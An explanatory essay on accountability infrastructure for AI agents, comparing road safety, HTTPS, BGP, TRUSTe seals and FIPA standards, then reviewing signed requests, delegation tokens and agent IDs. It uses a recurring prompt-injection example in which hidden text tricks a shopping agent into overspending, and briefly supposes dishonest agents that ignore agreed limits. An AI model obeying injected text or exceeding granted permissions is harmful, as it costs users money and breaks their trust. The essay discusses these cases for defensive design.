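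For an AI agent, the equivalent of a lower speed is a limit on how much harm one mistake can do. Hidden text may still trick the agent into ordering ten printers, but the order will fail if the user's bank refuses any payment above $200.

The overall effect of the Safe System approach is harder to judge. Metropolitan Council's *Safe System Overview* (2022) reports that between 1994 and 2015 road deaths fell by 60–70% in Sweden and by 50–60% in the Netherlands, Australia and New Zealand. But it doesn't compare these countries with ones that didn't adopt the approach, and cars and emergency medicine also improved over those two decades.

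Safer people and safer vehicles are two of the five elements of the Safe System approach, so it does not put infrastructure first. *Safe System Approach Overview* (Petrucci, 2024) divides responsibility among planners, builders, vehicle manufacturers, police and road users. Someone who applied the same thinking to AI would work on agents and infrastructure together.

### Better drivers on the same roads

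Driverless cars are the best evidence on the other side, because they replace the driver and leave the road as it was. Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities. The peer-reviewed *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) compares crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles with police-reported crashes of human drivers in the same places and on the same types of road. Per mile, Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections (confidence interval 87% to 99%) and 91% fewer such crashes in which an airbag went off (76% to 98%). None of the 11 types of crash was significantly more common than among human drivers.

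By June 2026 Waymo had driven 271.3 million such miles. It reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers. Its cars were in about 3 crashes with serious or fatal injuries, while human drivers would have been in about 58 over the same distance.

Those figures come from the company, but outside researchers have reached a similar conclusion. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) is a study by researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund. It used official crash reports and counted only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower than that of human drivers. The estimate is based on 64 crashes, and a rough calculation gives a 95% interval of 59% to 75%. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless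 cars crash less often than people* (2026), the rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where the data covered few miles.

These comparisons favor the cars in one respect, since the human average includes drivers who were drunk or tired. The results also apply only to the conditions in which Waymo drove. Its cars keep to urban roads that the company has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026), and its current cities get little snow. But these caveats can't fully explain differences this large.

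This matters more for AI agents than the failure of driving courses does. A driving instructor has to change one person's habits at a time, and that person may ignore the lesson. Engineers can test a change to an AI driver and then install it in every car, and developers can update AI agents in much the same way. If agents are more like Waymo's cars than like human drivers, the traffic analogy gives no reason to expect little from work on the agents themselves.

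Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did, but were hit from behind only 40% less often. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) found that in the more serious rear-end crashes involving driverless cars from several companies, the driverless car hit another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times another vehicle hit it (95% interval 5 to 23). Human-driven cars strike and are struck equally often. As a driver gets better, a larger share of its crashes comes from other people's mistakes, which further improvement can only partly prevent. An honest shopping agent dealing with dishonest merchants would be in a similar position.

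Nobody outside the companies could have measured any of this without infrastructure. A federal order requires companies to report crashes, though not mileage, which Waymo publishes voluntarily. The crash reports are imperfect because the companies write the descriptions. Jang had a language model read these descriptions and decide which vehicle hit the other. The recorded points of contact, which Jang used for the main estimate, showed that the automated car had hit the other vehicle in 26 crashes, but the model identified only 7 of them from the descriptions. Developers who describe their own agents' incidents would have the same motive to choose their words carefully.

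The two bodies of research are compatible because roundabout studies test a new road layout with the same drivers, while Waymo studies test a new driver on existing roads. Waymo's cars still relied on traffic lights, lane markings and other drivers who mostly obeyed the rules, and nobody has tested how well they would do without those.

### Where agents differ from cars

A highway authority can replace a junction with a roundabout without asking drivers for permission, and every driver who arrives then has to use it. Agent infrastructure rarely has an owner with that power. Two companies may choose incompatible protocols, and a merchant may ignore a registry. Applying the roundabout figures to agent infrastructure therefore assumes nearly full adoption, which is hard for a new protocol to achieve.

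Drivers can sometimes avoid infrastructure too, by taking another street. This doesn't seem to have cancelled the benefits of speed cameras, since Cochrane found that crashes also fell across wider areas, by 9% to 35%. But a detour takes extra time and fuel, while an agent might switch from a monitored channel to the shop's ordinary website in a second or two.

Cars are also expensive to copy, whereas a thief can start a thousand instances of an agent, each with a new name. Human drivers usually make mistakes at different times and for different reasons, but instances of one model may all be misled by the same hidden text at about the same time. Agent infrastructure therefore has to handle many identical failures at once, although a single update may fix them all.

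A car is in one country at a time, and that country's authorities decide what the junction looks like. In the printer sale, the user, the merchant and the companies that made their agents could be in four different countries, so no single government would control the whole transaction.

The National Academies guide shows that road engineers plan for people who break the rules, but few drivers study a roundabout to find a way to defeat it. Fraudsters would study an escrow service for that purpose and share what they learned. A system that handles mistakes well may fail once someone has a reason to attack it.

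Road researchers can count crashes and deaths, and they can estimate how bad a crash will be fairly well from its kinetic energy. Agents can lose money, leak private information or sign bad contracts, and no single measure covers all of these harms, so even a well-designed agent registry might be harder to evaluate than a roundabout.

Because of these differences, nobody can use the road figures to estimate how much harm agent infrastructure would prevent, or to rank it against making agents better. The research does support the narrower claim that if agents have to pass through a point somebody controls, changing that point can prevent serious harm even when the agents stay the same. A card network is such a point for any agent that pays by card, but a voluntary registry becomes one only if enough merchants refuse to deal with unregistered agents.

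## Lessons from internet protocols and earlier agent standards

Some voluntary protocols have become almost universal, while others have spread slowly or never been widely adopted. HTTPS spread to most of the web within a few years. Engineers are still securing BGP, the protocol that directs traffic between networks, decades after its introduction. TRUSTe's privacy seals were widely used but misled consumers. Long before language models, researchers wrote detailed standards for software agents, but few companies used them.

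These four histories can show how a protocol spread and that a kind of failure is possible, but not how often protocols fail, because nobody picked them at random. Chan and colleagues use HTTPS, BGP and TRUSTe to illustrate their own argument, and many protocols that nobody adopted left little record. AI agents also may not follow the same course, since an agent might switch protocols far more easily than a phone company replaces its routers.

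### HTTPS

HTTPS lets a browser check which website it has reached and stops outsiders from reading or altering what the two exchange. It works as follows:

1. The owner of a shop's website creates two linked keys, one private and one public, and asks a certificate authority for a certificate.
2. The authority checks that the applicant controls the site's domain name, then signs a certificate that links the name to the public key.
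3. When a customer visits, the site sends the certificate. The browser checks that the name is right and that the signature leads back to an authority it trusts.
4. The site proves that it holds the private key, and the two computers agree on a new secret key to encrypt their messages.

The certificate is no evidence that the shop is honest. A fraudster who controls a domain can get one too.

*HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) reports that 30–45% of page visits in Google's Chrome browser used HTTPS in 2015, depending on the type of device. By about 2020, the figure was 95–99%.

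Website owners used to pay for certificates, but in 2015 a non-profit authority called Let's Encrypt began issuing them for free. Faster processors let most sites encrypt traffic with little extra load. Browsers also started to label unencrypted pages "Not secure", so shops had reason to worry about losing customers. These changes happened at around the same time, and the Chrome figures don't separate their effects.

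HTTPS also had an advantage that many agent protocols will lack. Nearly every browser already supported it, so a shop that switched got the full benefit even if no other shop did.

Growth in HTTPS use largely stopped after 2020. Much of the remaining unencrypted traffic goes to private addresses, such as the settings page of a home router. Millions of routers use the same address, 192.168.0.1, so a certificate authority has no single owner to check. Excluding these private sites raises the share of visits using HTTPS on Linux computers from 84% to nearly 97%. A registry of agents would have the same problem if two agents could share a name.

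Some public sites did not face this obstacle. Thompson and colleagues contacted companies responsible for much of the unencrypted traffic and found that many could have switched to HTTPS without much difficulty but had given it no attention. Google therefore put more pressure on sites to switch. *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections* (DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues, 2026) describes the change: since October 2026, Chrome has asked all users for permission before making an insecure connection. This was bearable only because most sites had already switched. In an earlier trial that covered only public sites, the median user saw less than one warning a week.

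A browser maker can also change the rules for sites that already comply. Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) announced on 3 December that Chrome would stop trusting certificate authorities' P-256 keys, a common type, on 15 March 2027. Sites that depend on those keys have three and a half months to get a new certificate, or Chrome will show their visitors a full-page warning.

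Chan and colleagues suggest that a certification system could warn agents not to deal with other agents that lack certain safeguards, much as browsers warn users about websites without HTTPS. But HTTPS had a few browser makers whose software connected most users to most websites. Agents would need an equivalent, perhaps a company whose software many of them use to reach shops. Such a company could also impose rules that mainly helped itself.

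### BGP and the YouTube outage

The internet consists of about 80,000 networks, run by phone companies, universities, cloud providers and others. Under the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP), each network announces to its neighbours which blocks of internet addresses it can reach, and the neighbours pass the announcement on. BGP itself cannot check whether an announcement is true.

In February 2008 the government of Pakistan ordered the country's internet providers to block YouTube. According to *A Pakistani ISP "Hijacks" Youtube* (2008), a blog post from the day of the outage, Pakistan Telecom set up its own machines with YouTube's addresses, so that its customers' requests would go to those machines. It could have filtered out the addresses instead.

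RIPE NCC's *YouTube Hijacking*, a reconstruction by the registry that manages internet addresses in Europe and the Middle East, describes how the false route then leaked. YouTube was announcing a block of 1,024 addresses, and Pakistan Telecom announced 256 of them. When two announcements overlap, routers follow the more specific one, so they preferred Pakistan Telecom's. PCCW Global, a larger company that connected Pakistan Telecom to the rest of the internet, passed the announcement on, and within two minutes it had spread around the world.

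YouTube responded after 80 minutes by announcing the same 256 addresses, which recovered only part of the traffic. It then announced two blocks of 128, which took priority in the networks that received them, but many networks never did. The hijack ended after 2 hours and 14 minutes, when PCCW withdrew the false route.

PCCW could have prevented this with existing tools. An analysis on CircleID, a website about internet infrastructure, argued that a provider should limit which announcements it accepts from a customer. It called the underlying problem "transitive trust", since other networks trusted PCCW, which had trusted Pakistan Telecom. Chains of AI agents that hand tasks to one another could fail in the same way.

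Engineers had already proposed cryptographic versions of BGP, but CircleID warned that these might overload routers. The approach that eventually spread leaves BGP unchanged and adds a separate set of signed records. The holder of a block of addresses publishes a record, called a route origin authorisation (ROA), that states which network may announce the block. Other networks compare announcements with these records and reject any that conflict. If YouTube had published a suitable record and PCCW had checked it, PCCW would have rejected the false route.

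Publishing records took a long time to become normal. They first covered a majority of routes in IPv4, the older of the internet's two address systems, in May 2024, 16 years after the YouTube outage, according to NANOG's *RPKI ROV Deployment Reaches Major Milestone* (2024). APNIC's weekly *IPv4 Routing Table Report* (2026) counted valid records for 59% of IPv4 routes in February and, in the edition posted to a RIPE mailing list on 5 December 2026, for 71% (774,585 of 1,089,146).

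China probably accounts for much of that rise. Kentik's *China Rolls out the ROAs* describes how the national registry raised China's coverage from 4% to 81% between April and July 2026 by publishing records for the country's main internet providers. A few organisations can make a big difference elsewhere too. Gouda, Fontugne and Testart (2025) estimated that ten organisations could raise worldwide IPv4 coverage by 7%, and that 47% of the uncovered IPv4 routes could be covered with minimal effort.

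Fewer networks check the records. APNIC's *Routing security in APAC* (2026) reports that in February 2026, only 26.6% of researchers' test points were behind networks that rejected invalid routes. Publishing a record is easy and carries little risk, but a network that rejects routes may cut off legitimate traffic if someone else's record is wrong. For example, Kentik reports that North Korea knocked the whole country offline by making a mistake in a record for its own addresses.

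The 26.6% figure understates the protection because large networks matter more than small ones. Kentik found that invalid routes rarely reach more than a third of the internet because many major networks reject them. An agent registry might likewise work without every merchant's help if the largest payment companies checked it.

These records confirm which network a route should lead to, but they can't stop an attacker from falsely claiming to be one step away from that network. Another kind of record, known as ASPA, lists the providers a network uses, so that others can spot an implausible path. About 0.5% of networks had an ASPA record in January 2026, according to NANOG's *RPKI's 2025 Year in Review* (2026), and 2.5% had one in July, according to Ipregistry's *RPKI Covers 67% of Routes* (2026).

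BGP is Chan and colleagues' main example of lock-in, the difficulty of leaving a flawed protocol that everyone uses. It supports their point, but it also shows that such a protocol can be made more secure without being replaced. In a fully signed version of BGP, each network signs the route before passing it on. This protects a route only if every network along it takes part, so the first networks to adopt it gain very little. Separate records work with the old protocol, and security improves somewhat each time a large network starts checking them. If an agent protocol turns out to be insecure, an addition like these records will probably spread faster than a replacement, though it could still take ten or twenty years.

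### TRUSTe and the wrong kind of customer

TRUSTe's privacy certificates came with a seal that websites could show visitors. By 2006 about 1,500 sites had one, and Microsoft and eBay displayed theirs prominently. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had endorsed private certification in 1999 as an alternative to comprehensive regulation of online privacy.

Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, tested whether sites with trust seals were more trustworthy than sites without them. Adverse selection happens when an offer mainly attracts the people its provider least wants, as when bad drivers buy the most insurance or dishonest sites seek seals that are easy to get.

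For a seal to be a good sign, trustworthy sites must be more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones:

P(seal | trustworthy) > P(seal | untrustworthy)

Edelman took data on about half a million popular sites from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software tested websites automatically. The software gave each site's sign-up form a different email address and counted the messages that arrived. It also installed the programs each site offered on a separate virtual computer and scanned for spyware. Edelman compared the results with the membership lists of TRUSTe and a rival, BBBOnLine.

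| Sites | Number | Untrustworthy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without a TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With a BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |

The inequality fails for TRUSTe. About 0.17% of the trustworthy sites had its seal, compared with 0.38% of the untrustworthy ones, so a careful customer should have trusted a site slightly less after seeing the seal.

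Sites that send emails or offer downloads have more ways to fail SiteAdvisor's tests and might also be more likely to buy a seal, so Edelman repeated the comparison among only those sites. The TRUSTe result was weaker but still statistically significant. It also held when Edelman adjusted for a site's popularity and whether its address ended in .com or .org.

TRUSTe objected that SiteAdvisor was not an authority on privacy. This is reasonable, since a site can send hundreds of emails a week and still follow its privacy policy. But customers who saw a seal probably expected more than compliance with a policy. TRUSTe also explained that one of four bad sites Edelman had named was on its list by mistake and had never held a seal. Such mistakes would have to account for about 28 of the 50 untrustworthy sites to explain the whole difference. Edelman also sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, which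 is a possible conflict of interest.

TRUSTe had little reason to be strict, because the companies it certified paid it up to $7,999 a year and it earned nothing from those it turned away. It relied mainly on applicants' own descriptions of their practices. Edelman found that TRUSTe had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and had required no changes in response.

Customers might eventually have learned to ignore the seal, which would have made it worthless to dishonest sites. Edelman suggests that they learned slowly, so the good reputation of TRUSTe's first members helped later ones. The membership data fit this explanation. None of the 28 sites certified in January 1998 was untrustworthy, but 3.4% of the 1,554 certified in January 2006 were. Edelman had only recent test results, so these figures depend on the assumption that sites' behaviour hadn't changed.

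BBBOnLine checked applicants more thoroughly, and its members look better in the table, although three bad sites are too few for a firm conclusion. Its checks were also slow, and it had issued only 631 privacy certificates when it closed the scheme to new applicants. Certifiers of AI agents could face the same choice between a careful scheme with few members and a lax one with many.

Enforcement against TRUSTe came only after years of alleged lapses. The FTC (2015), announcing a final order against the company, alleged that it had skipped more than 1,000 promised annual reviews between 2006 and 2013. According to the law firm Winston & Strawn, TRUSTe said these were less than 10% of the reviews due. TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000, or less than $200 for each missed review, and to report in more detail on its certification of children's websites.

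MediaPost's *TRUSTe Finalizes Settlement With FTC* reports that consumer groups called the sum "far too low to deter future violations". The FTC replied that it was a significant portion of what clients had paid for the missing reviews. This suggests that TRUSTe may have kept some of the money. If so, the penalty was too small to deter violations, like an escrow deposit set too low.

HTTPS certificates avoid some of these problems because they make a much narrower claim: that someone controls a domain. A computer can check this in seconds, and browsers can stop trusting an authority that issues bad certificates. It is harder to establish whether a company respects its customers' privacy, and no browser automatically rejected TRUSTe's seals when TRUSTe's standards slipped.

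### Agent standards before language models

Robert Kahn and Vint Cerf, who designed the internet's basic protocols, proposed software agents called "knowbots" in 1988. Knowbots would travel between computers to find information in digital libraries for their users. The proposal also included shared services, such as servers to register documents and keep accounts of their use.

In the early 1990s, researchers funded by DARPA, the American defence research agency, developed KQML, a common language for agents. *Governance of Autonomous Agents on the Web* (Kampik, Mansour and colleagues, 2022) explains that KQML was based on "performatives", which label what a message is meant to do, such as ask for something or state a fact. A later standard from the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA) superseded KQML.

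FIPA also standardised whole conversations. In its "contract net" protocol, an agent invites others to bid for a task. The user's agent from the printer sale could use it like this:

1. It sends three merchants' agents a call for proposals for a printer costing no more than $200, with a deadline for replies.
2. One merchant's agent refuses, and the other two propose prices of $190 and $180.
3. The user's agent accepts the $180 proposal and rejects the other.
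4. The chosen merchant's agent later reports that it has delivered the printer or that it has failed.

Each message names its performative, sender and receiver, and can also identify the conversation it belongs to and the vocabulary it uses. The performative keeps the agents from mistaking an enquiry for an order. But the protocol neither makes the merchant deliver nor checks that a report of delivery is true.

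FIPA's definitions made this harder to fix. An agent is supposed to believe whatever it informs another agent of, but nobody outside the agent can check what it believes. A merchant's agent could therefore break this rule without anyone being able to prove it.

Researchers in Barcelona developed "electronic institutions", which set rules for agents' messages rather than their beliefs. A designer used a program called ISLANDER to specify the agents' roles, the stages of their dealings and the messages each role could send at each stage. Another program, AMELI, enforced these rules by making every agent communicate through a "governor", software that passed on only the messages allowed at that point.

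In the printer sale, such an institution could block a payment until the merchant had quoted a price and refuse a second order while the first was unpaid, regardless of who made the agents or how they worked. Electronic institutions are therefore close to what Chan and colleagues now call agent infrastructure, and they show that external enforcement is technically feasible. But two agents could still avoid the rules by making their deal somewhere else.

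These ideas saw little use on the open web. When Kampik and colleagues reviewed the field in 2022, they found plenty of academic work, but industry had barely begun to use it, and FIPA had received little attention in recent years. They trace part of the problem to a split between agent researchers, who concentrated on how agents should communicate and cooperate, and web researchers, who worked on data and services that any program could reach over HTTP. A web developer could call a service directly with the inputs it needed, whereas in KQML a service ran only as a by-product of a request for information.

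Another, simpler explanation for FIPA's failure is lack of demand. Agents of that period could do little outside the narrow tasks their programmers had prepared, and both sides of an exchange needed a shared, formal vocabulary. A shop had no reason to describe every product in FIPA's terms when hardly any customers had an agent. If lack of demand was the main cause, FIPA's failure is weak evidence against agent standards today.

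Language models have removed some of these obstacles, because two agents can now clarify unfamiliar terms in plain English. Chan and colleagues describe a recent protocol in which agents negotiate in ordinary language, then agree on a more efficient format for later messages. Newer standards also build on the web instead of competing with it. Google's A2A, for instance, sends messages over HTTP.

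The history of BGP supports building agent infrastructure early, because engineers have spent many years adding checks that the protocol lacked when it spread. FIPA's history supports waiting, since FIPA worked out detailed rules before agents were capable enough to need them. One sensible compromise would be to settle early only what is hard to add later, such as a way for agents to prove who sent a message, and to leave the rules for bargaining until people know how agents bargain in practice.

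## Designs that tie an agent's actions to someone accountable

A merchant who receives an agent's order for the $200 printer wants to know which agent sent it, whom the agent acts for, what that person has allowed, and who is responsible for the money if the payment fails. Each question needs a different design. Signed web requests identify the company that runs an agent. Delegation tokens show what a user has permitted, agent IDs distinguish one instance from another, and identity binding connects an agent to a legal person.

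### Signed web requests

Websites have long recognised automated visitors by the names in their requests and by their internet addresses, but both are weak evidence. A program can send any name, so a thief's agent can pose as a well-known one. Addresses are harder to fake, but many agents run on rented computers whose addresses belong to a cloud company. In *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, Meunier and Major (2026) propose that agents sign their requests instead. Their protocol builds on HTTP Message Signatures, an existing standard for signing parts of a web request, and is the core of Web Bot Auth, a project of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body.

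Suppose the company that runs the user's agent owns the domain shopper.example. The protocol works as follows:

1. The company creates a private key and a public key, and publishes the public one in a directory at a fixed address on its domain.
2. The agent prepares a request to the shop. It lists the parts it will sign, including the shop's domain name and the location of the directory, and adds the time, an expiry time and a code for the key.
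3. The agent signs these with the private key and attaches the signature to the request.
4. The shop fetches the directory, unless it already has a recent copy, and finds the key that matches the code.
5. The shop uses that key to check the signature, and makes sure that it hasn't expired.

If the directory is offline, the shop may not be able to check the signature. Meunier and Major advise shops to treat such a request as unverified rather than invalid, because a failed download is not evidence of bad faith.

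A valid signature proves that someone with a key published at shopper.example signed the listed parts of the request. It doesn't show that the company is honest or that the user wanted a printer. A fraudster can register a domain and sign every request correctly, then register another domain once shops block the first. The protocol mainly helps honest companies, because fraudsters can no longer impersonate them and shops can reward a good record.

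The signature may also cover less than the merchant expects. The protocol lets an agent sign the shop's domain name without signing the page address or the contents of an order. Someone who intercepts a signed request to view a printer could then attach the same signature to an order for ten printers. This works until the signature expires, and Meunier and Major recommend a limit of no more than 24 hours. An agent can also sign the page address and a short code computed from the order, so that changing either makes the signature invalid. An exact copy of the order would still pass unless the shop rejects repeats.

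Stolen keys are another weakness. The company can remove a stolen key from its directory, but shops with a saved copy of the directory will accept the key until they fetch a new copy. The sample directory in the draft lets them keep a copy for a day.

Cloudflare's *The age of agents* describes agents that take instructions from individual users while the platform that hosts them signs their requests, so one signature may stand for thousands of people. A shop can recognise the platform but can't tell an honest buyer from a thief with a stolen card. In November 2026 Cloudflare offered the websites it protects a partial solution called a Hashed User ID. Rijo reported in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (2026) that a site can use the ID to act against one abusive account without blocking everyone else who uses the same agent. The site still doesn't learn who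 the user is.

Signing is voluntary, and even large companies have only started. Meta was signing few of its Muse agent's requests in October 2026, according to Rijo's *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* (2026). A shop can sometimes recognise an unsigned agent by its behaviour. In *Whose Agent Are You?*, Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) built a test website and recorded the timing of requests, connection settings, and mouse and keyboard use. A simple classifier used this data to distinguish six agent systems from one another, from people and from older web crawlers with 100% accuracy. It was much less accurate when it had only three requests to work from, and agent makers who wanted to avoid detection could probably change some of these signals. The method also identifies only the software and not the person using it.

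Some agents work inside the user's own browser, where a shop may be unable to tell them from the logged-in user. *Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026) therefore recommends limits on the action, such as a spending cap or a fresh confirmation from the user, which apply whether the user or the agent is clicking.

### Permission from the user

Many services already use OAuth 2.0, a standard that lets a user give one service limited access to another. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an online calendar that reads a traveller's itinerary from an airline. Once the user agrees, the calendar receives a token, a piece of data that it presents with its requests. OpenID Connect, an extension of OAuth, adds an ID token with information about the user. The company that issues the ID token, such as Google, is the OpenID provider.

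Agents fit this system badly. *AI Identity* (2026) explains that if an agent uses its user's token, the shop can't tell the agent from the user. OAuth is also designed for a person to be there to consent, but an agent may find a new shop while its user is asleep.

South and colleagues propose an extension with a separate token for the agent's permission:

1. The user logs in to the OpenID provider, which issues the usual ID token.
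2. The user registers the agent with the provider, or the agent's developer does this automatically. The agent gets its own ID token.
3. The user signs a delegation token that refers to both ID tokens and sets limits.
4. The agent presents the tokens to the merchant, who verifies them through the provider and compares the order with the limits.

South and colleagues describe the contents of the delegation token but don't fix a format. For the printer, it might look like this invented example:

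| Field | Value | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| User | Code computed from the user's ID token | Shows whom the agent acts for |
| Agent | Code computed from the agent's ID token | Prevents another agent from using the token |
| Goal | Buy one printer | Helps the merchant direct the agent |
| Permitted actions | View products; place one order | Limits what the agent can do |
| Spending limit | $200 including delivery | Limits the loss from a mistake |
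| Shop | printers.example | Makes the token useless elsewhere |
| Expiry | 5 December 2026, 18:00 | Ends the permission |
| Cancellation address | users.example/cancelled | Lets the merchant check for a change of mind |
| Log address | users.example/log | Lets the merchant record what happened |
| Signature | The user's signature | Reveals forgery or alteration |

A valid token proves that the user gave this agent these permissions. If hidden text tricks the agent into ordering ten printers for $2,000, the order exceeds the limit and an honest merchant will refuse it. A merchant who planted the text has no reason to refuse, so the user's bank or card company would have to enforce the limit. The token also can't prove that the order is what the user wanted, so a $190 printer that doesn't fit on the user's desk would pass every check.

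Few users will want to fill in ten fields. South and colleagues suggest that users describe the limits in an ordinary sentence, which a language model turns into precise rules for them to approve. Conventional software can then enforce the rules, so the limits hold even if someone later tricks the agent. But the model could misunderstand the sentence, or an attacker could trick it into writing rules that allow more than the user intended. The user may not catch this, because people who see many approval prompts start to accept them without reading.

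### When one agent delegates to another

Suppose the user's shopping agent finds the printer and asks a payment agent from another company to order it. The payment agent uses a tool on an MCP server, and the server contacts the merchant. *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (Huang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) explains that a service behind an MCP server deals only with the server and can't see which agent called it. The merchant would therefore not know who the user is or which agents were involved.

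Trent (2026), in *Protocols Are Converging. Identity Is Not*, compares several ways for the system in the middle to handle this, including:

- Using its own account. This is easy to set up, but the merchant's records show only the server, and the user's $200 limit disappears. The server's account may allow much larger orders.
- Passing on the user's token unchanged. The MCP specification discourages this, because the token was meant for a different recipient. If services accepted such tokens anyway, any of them could reuse a customer's token somewhere else.
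- Exchanging the token for a new one that works only at this merchant. The new token can keep the user's identity in a field called "sub" and add the agent's in a field called "act".

Trent recommends the exchange with both fields because it lets the merchant see that a particular user ordered through a particular agent. A company can arrange this within its own systems, but it is much harder when a task passes from agent to agent and each belongs to a different company. *AI Identity* found no production-ready standard that lets every service along such a chain trace the permission back to a person.

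Web Bot Auth doesn't show that an agent authorised a remote browser to act for it, as Meunier and Major point out. The agent and the browser can both sign the same request, but their signatures show only that the browser forwarded a request with the agent's signature on it.

South and colleagues suggest that an agent given a task should first restate its permissions precisely, for example as one payment of up to $200 to one merchant. The user or agent that assigned the task would then approve the restatement. This leaves a useful record for later disputes, but a dishonest agent could agree to one limit and apply another.

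Some MCP servers also fail to tell apart the agents that call them. They check permission once and then carry out requests from any caller, so a stranger's agent can use access that a user granted to a different agent. Huang and colleagues found missing or reused permission checks in nearly half of the servers they examined.

### Agent IDs and certificates

Chan and colleagues suggest that agent IDs could also link sub-agents to the agent that created them. Suppose one customer's agent starts three sub-agents to compare prices, and they place hundreds of false orders. If each sub-agent's ID leads back to its parent, the merchant can block all three without affecting other customers. The link could also expose someone who splits a harmful task into innocent-looking steps among different sub-agents. OAuth tokens can't provide this link, because each token works with only one service and nothing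 connects a sub-agent's token to its parent.

An agent's ID needs protection against forgery. South and colleagues, drawing on earlier work by Chan, list three attacks: altering an ID on its way to the recipient, inventing an ID and attributing it to a well-known company, and attaching a genuine ID to a different agent. A signature that covers both the ID and the agent's output guards against all three, but even a harmless change to the output, such as new formatting, then invalidates the signature.

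An agent also has little reason to declare its sub-agents unless merchants turn away agents without IDs. That is difficult for a merchant that also serves ordinary software, which has no such IDs. If the merchant can't tell the two apart, an agent can avoid the rule by posing as ordinary software.

An agent's developer, its user or an outside auditor could sign the certificates that an ID carries. The merchant can easily check who signed a certificate. Whether the claim is true is a harder question, and the answer varies a great deal:

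| Possible claim | Why a counterparty might care | How far anyone can verify it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can use only certain tools | It can do less damage | Fairly well, if an auditor can inspect the system that controls the tools |
| A person approves every purchase | Someone has a chance to catch mistakes | An auditor can confirm that the person clicked, but not that they read the order |
| The agent deletes confidential information after a negotiation | The other side can speak more freely | Only with access to the agent's memory |
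| The agent has a certain level of ability | A stronger agent might manipulate a weaker one | Partly, because users can modify an agent after its developer has tested it |
| The agent will never break a safety rule | The counterparty could trust it completely | Not with present methods |

Chan and colleagues describe the last two problems. To measure a modified agent's abilities, an auditor would probably have to study records of its behaviour, which may contain the user's private information, and no known method does this reliably without exposing that information. Useful guarantees about how an agent will behave in general are still a research problem, and a certificate that promised them would create false confidence, as the website seals did.

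A true claim about an agent can go out of date, because the agent's memory and behaviour change as it works. Researchers haven't settled how a merchant could confirm that a certificate belongs to the instance it is dealing with. Auditing the companies that develop or host agents would avoid some of this work, but it won't be enough if many people modify agents and run them on their own computers.

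Certificates may be most useful for stating an agent's limitations. South and colleagues imagine a doctor whose agent can read only text. A medical portal gives the agent a patient's full record, including a specialist's video, and the agent recommends a diagnosis without using the video. The doctor overlooks its routine warning that it didn't use all the information. If the agent's credentials had included this limitation, the portal could have asked a person to review the video. Claims about limitations need less checking than claims about safety, since few developers have a reason to invent weaknesses.

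### Someone to answer for the payment

Identity binding is meant to link an agent to a person or company, so that a merchant has someone to pursue if the agent's payment fails. The law already requires banks to verify their customers, but an ordinary website login may lead only to a pseudonym, as Chan and colleagues point out. The identity could be that of the user, an employer, or an insurer that has agreed to cover the agent's mistakes.

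The merchant doesn't need the name in advance. Chan and colleagues suggest a trusted intermediary, which could work as follows in the printer sale:

1. The user proves their identity to the intermediary, perhaps a bank.
2. The bank gives the agent a signed statement that it knows who is responsible, with a reference number but no name.
3. The merchant checks the statement and ships the printer.
4. If the payment fails, the merchant sends the bank the reference number and evidence of the debt.
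5. The bank reveals the name or handles the claim itself.

Internet providers play a similar role when they identify a customer for a criminal investigation. The hard part is deciding what evidence the merchant must supply. If the bank requires a court order, few merchants will seek one for $200. If it requires only a complaint, a dishonest merchant could invent a dispute to learn a customer's name.

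The statement proves that the bank checked someone's identity and linked it to the agent, but not that this person has $200 or is legally responsible. If a thief takes over the agent, the reference number leads to an innocent user.

Buyers need the same assurance about merchants. South and colleagues discuss Air Canada, which argued that it wasn't liable for what its website's chatbot told a customer. A Canadian tribunal disagreed, but that customer at least knew whose chatbot it was.

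Good records of permission might also settle some disputes. Under the doctrine of apparent authority, people can be bound by what a representative did if a reasonable outsider would have believed that the representative had permission. With a delegation token, the merchant can check the permission instead of guessing. South and colleagues also compare the token to the security procedures in a law on electronic transactions that 49 US states have adopted. If two parties agree on such a procedure and one ignores it, the other may be able to avoid the effects of an error that the procedure would have caught. A merchant who had agreed to check tokens but accepted a $2,000 order from an agent with a $200 limit might therefore lose the sale. How courts will apply these rules to AI agents is still uncertain.

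### How finished the specifications are

The general-purpose standards are finished, but most of the additions for agents are drafts or research proposals. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (Nagabhushanaradhya, 2025) is another extension of OpenID Connect that adds standard fields for an agent's identity and chain of delegation. *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth* (Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier, 2026) defines a card on which a service that signs requests describes its identity, purpose, expected request rates and keys. The card is simpler than a certified agent ID because the service writes the description itself.

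| Specification | State | Use |
|---|---|---|
| OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect | Finished in 2012 and 2014 | Access on a user's behalf; login |
| OAuth token exchange | Finished | Replacing a token with one for the next service |
| HTTP Message Signatures | Finished | Signing parts of any web request |
| Web Bot Auth protocol | IETF working-group draft, September 2026 | Recognising the operator of an agent |
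| Signature Agent Card | Draft, June 2026 | A service's description of itself |
| South and colleagues' delegation token | Research proposal, January 2025 | A user's permission for an agent |
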